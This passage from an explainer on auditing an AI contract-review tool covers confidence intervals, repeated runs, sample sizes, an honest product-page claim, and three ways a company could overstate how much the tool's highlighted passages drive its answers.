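where *m* is the number of questions per lease and ρ measures how alike the results are within a lease, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74 for problems from the same template, but typically only 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Nobody knows the value for leases. If it were 0.1, ten questions per lease would widen the interval by a factor of 1.38, and the net effect of removal would be 50 points with an interval of about 40 to 60. An auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot, but should take the pilot's questions from different leases, because Qiu found that splitting related problems between the pilot and the main test leaks information from one to the other.

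The auditor can also make the result more precise by averaging several runs of each version. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference between two models that the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points when each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points when each answers ten times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually adds more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

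The invented audit is an exception. Its answers are fairly stable, and most of the uncertainty arises because some questions depend on the passage and others don't. Even unlimited repeats would probably reduce the 7.6-point margin only to 6 or 7 points, while four times as many questions would halve the original margin. Repeats would be more useful for the individual verdicts, which currently rest on one run of each version. Each question's repeats should be averaged into one result, because treating ten runs of 200 questions as 2,000 separate results would make the interval far too narrow.

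Suppose the company then releases a new version and wants to know whether more of its highlights are needed and enough. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it. If 20% of answers move into the first row of the verdict table and 10% move out, δ is 0.10 and the variance is 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.29. The audit needs about 230 questions, so 200 are almost enough. To detect a 5-point improvement with the same 30% of answers moving, it needs about 930.

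### The sentence for the product page

The company could honestly print this:

We tested our system on 200 office leases, asking one question about each. For 104 questions (52%; 95% interval 45% to 59%), the system needed the highlighted passage to give its answer and could give the same answer from that passage alone. Its other answers may depend on summaries, other clauses or the model's general knowledge.

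This sentence is less attractive than "explainable", but a buyer can check it and compare it with a competitor's figure. The page should also give the date and the system version, because the result may not hold after the company changes the model. The sentence doesn't cover the displayed path, since every run edited only the answer call. The company would need another stage of replays before claiming anything about the path.

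NIST's voluntary draft guide for people who test language models makes similar recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the draft recommends reporting uncertainty, qualifying claims and not stretching a result beyond what the test covered. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which announced the draft, also asked for comments from those who read the results, such as procurement specialists.

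### Three ways to misreport the result

A company that skipped the placebo would report that 59% of its answers depended on the highlighted passage. That overstates the effect by only 9 points here, but the error grows as a system becomes less stable. If the placebo had changed 40% of the answers, the net effect would have been 19 points. Without a placebo, the company could improve its figure by making the model's output more random. Khan and Bhuyan advise anyone who edits an input and counts changed outputs to also "report the unedited baseline".

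The company could also publish the keep-only result, in which the highlighted passage alone restores 150 of 200 answers, or 75%. But the model also gave 46 of those 150 answers when the passage was removed. At least 10 of the 46 came back closed-book too, because only 36 of the 82 answers that survived removal did not. These closed-book answers would count toward the keep-only result even if the model had ignored the passage. Counting only answers that also changed on removal lowers the figure to 104.

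Finally, the 52% is an average, so a customer can't take it as the chance that the highlight on a particular answer is sound. The rate could be 80% for unusual terms and 20% for standard ones. Researchers at Princeton University made a similar point in a comment on the NIST draft. Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they argued that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right.

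Reporting each type of question separately would help, but it would leave few questions in each group. If 30 of 40 questions about unusual terms fall in the first row of the verdict table, the share is 75%, with an interval from 60% to 86%. When an answer matters, such as whether a tenant can leave in June, someone should test it directly by running the question repeatedly with and without the passage. Even if the average were 95%, one highlight in twenty would be unnecessary or incomplete, and it would look the same on the screen as the others.
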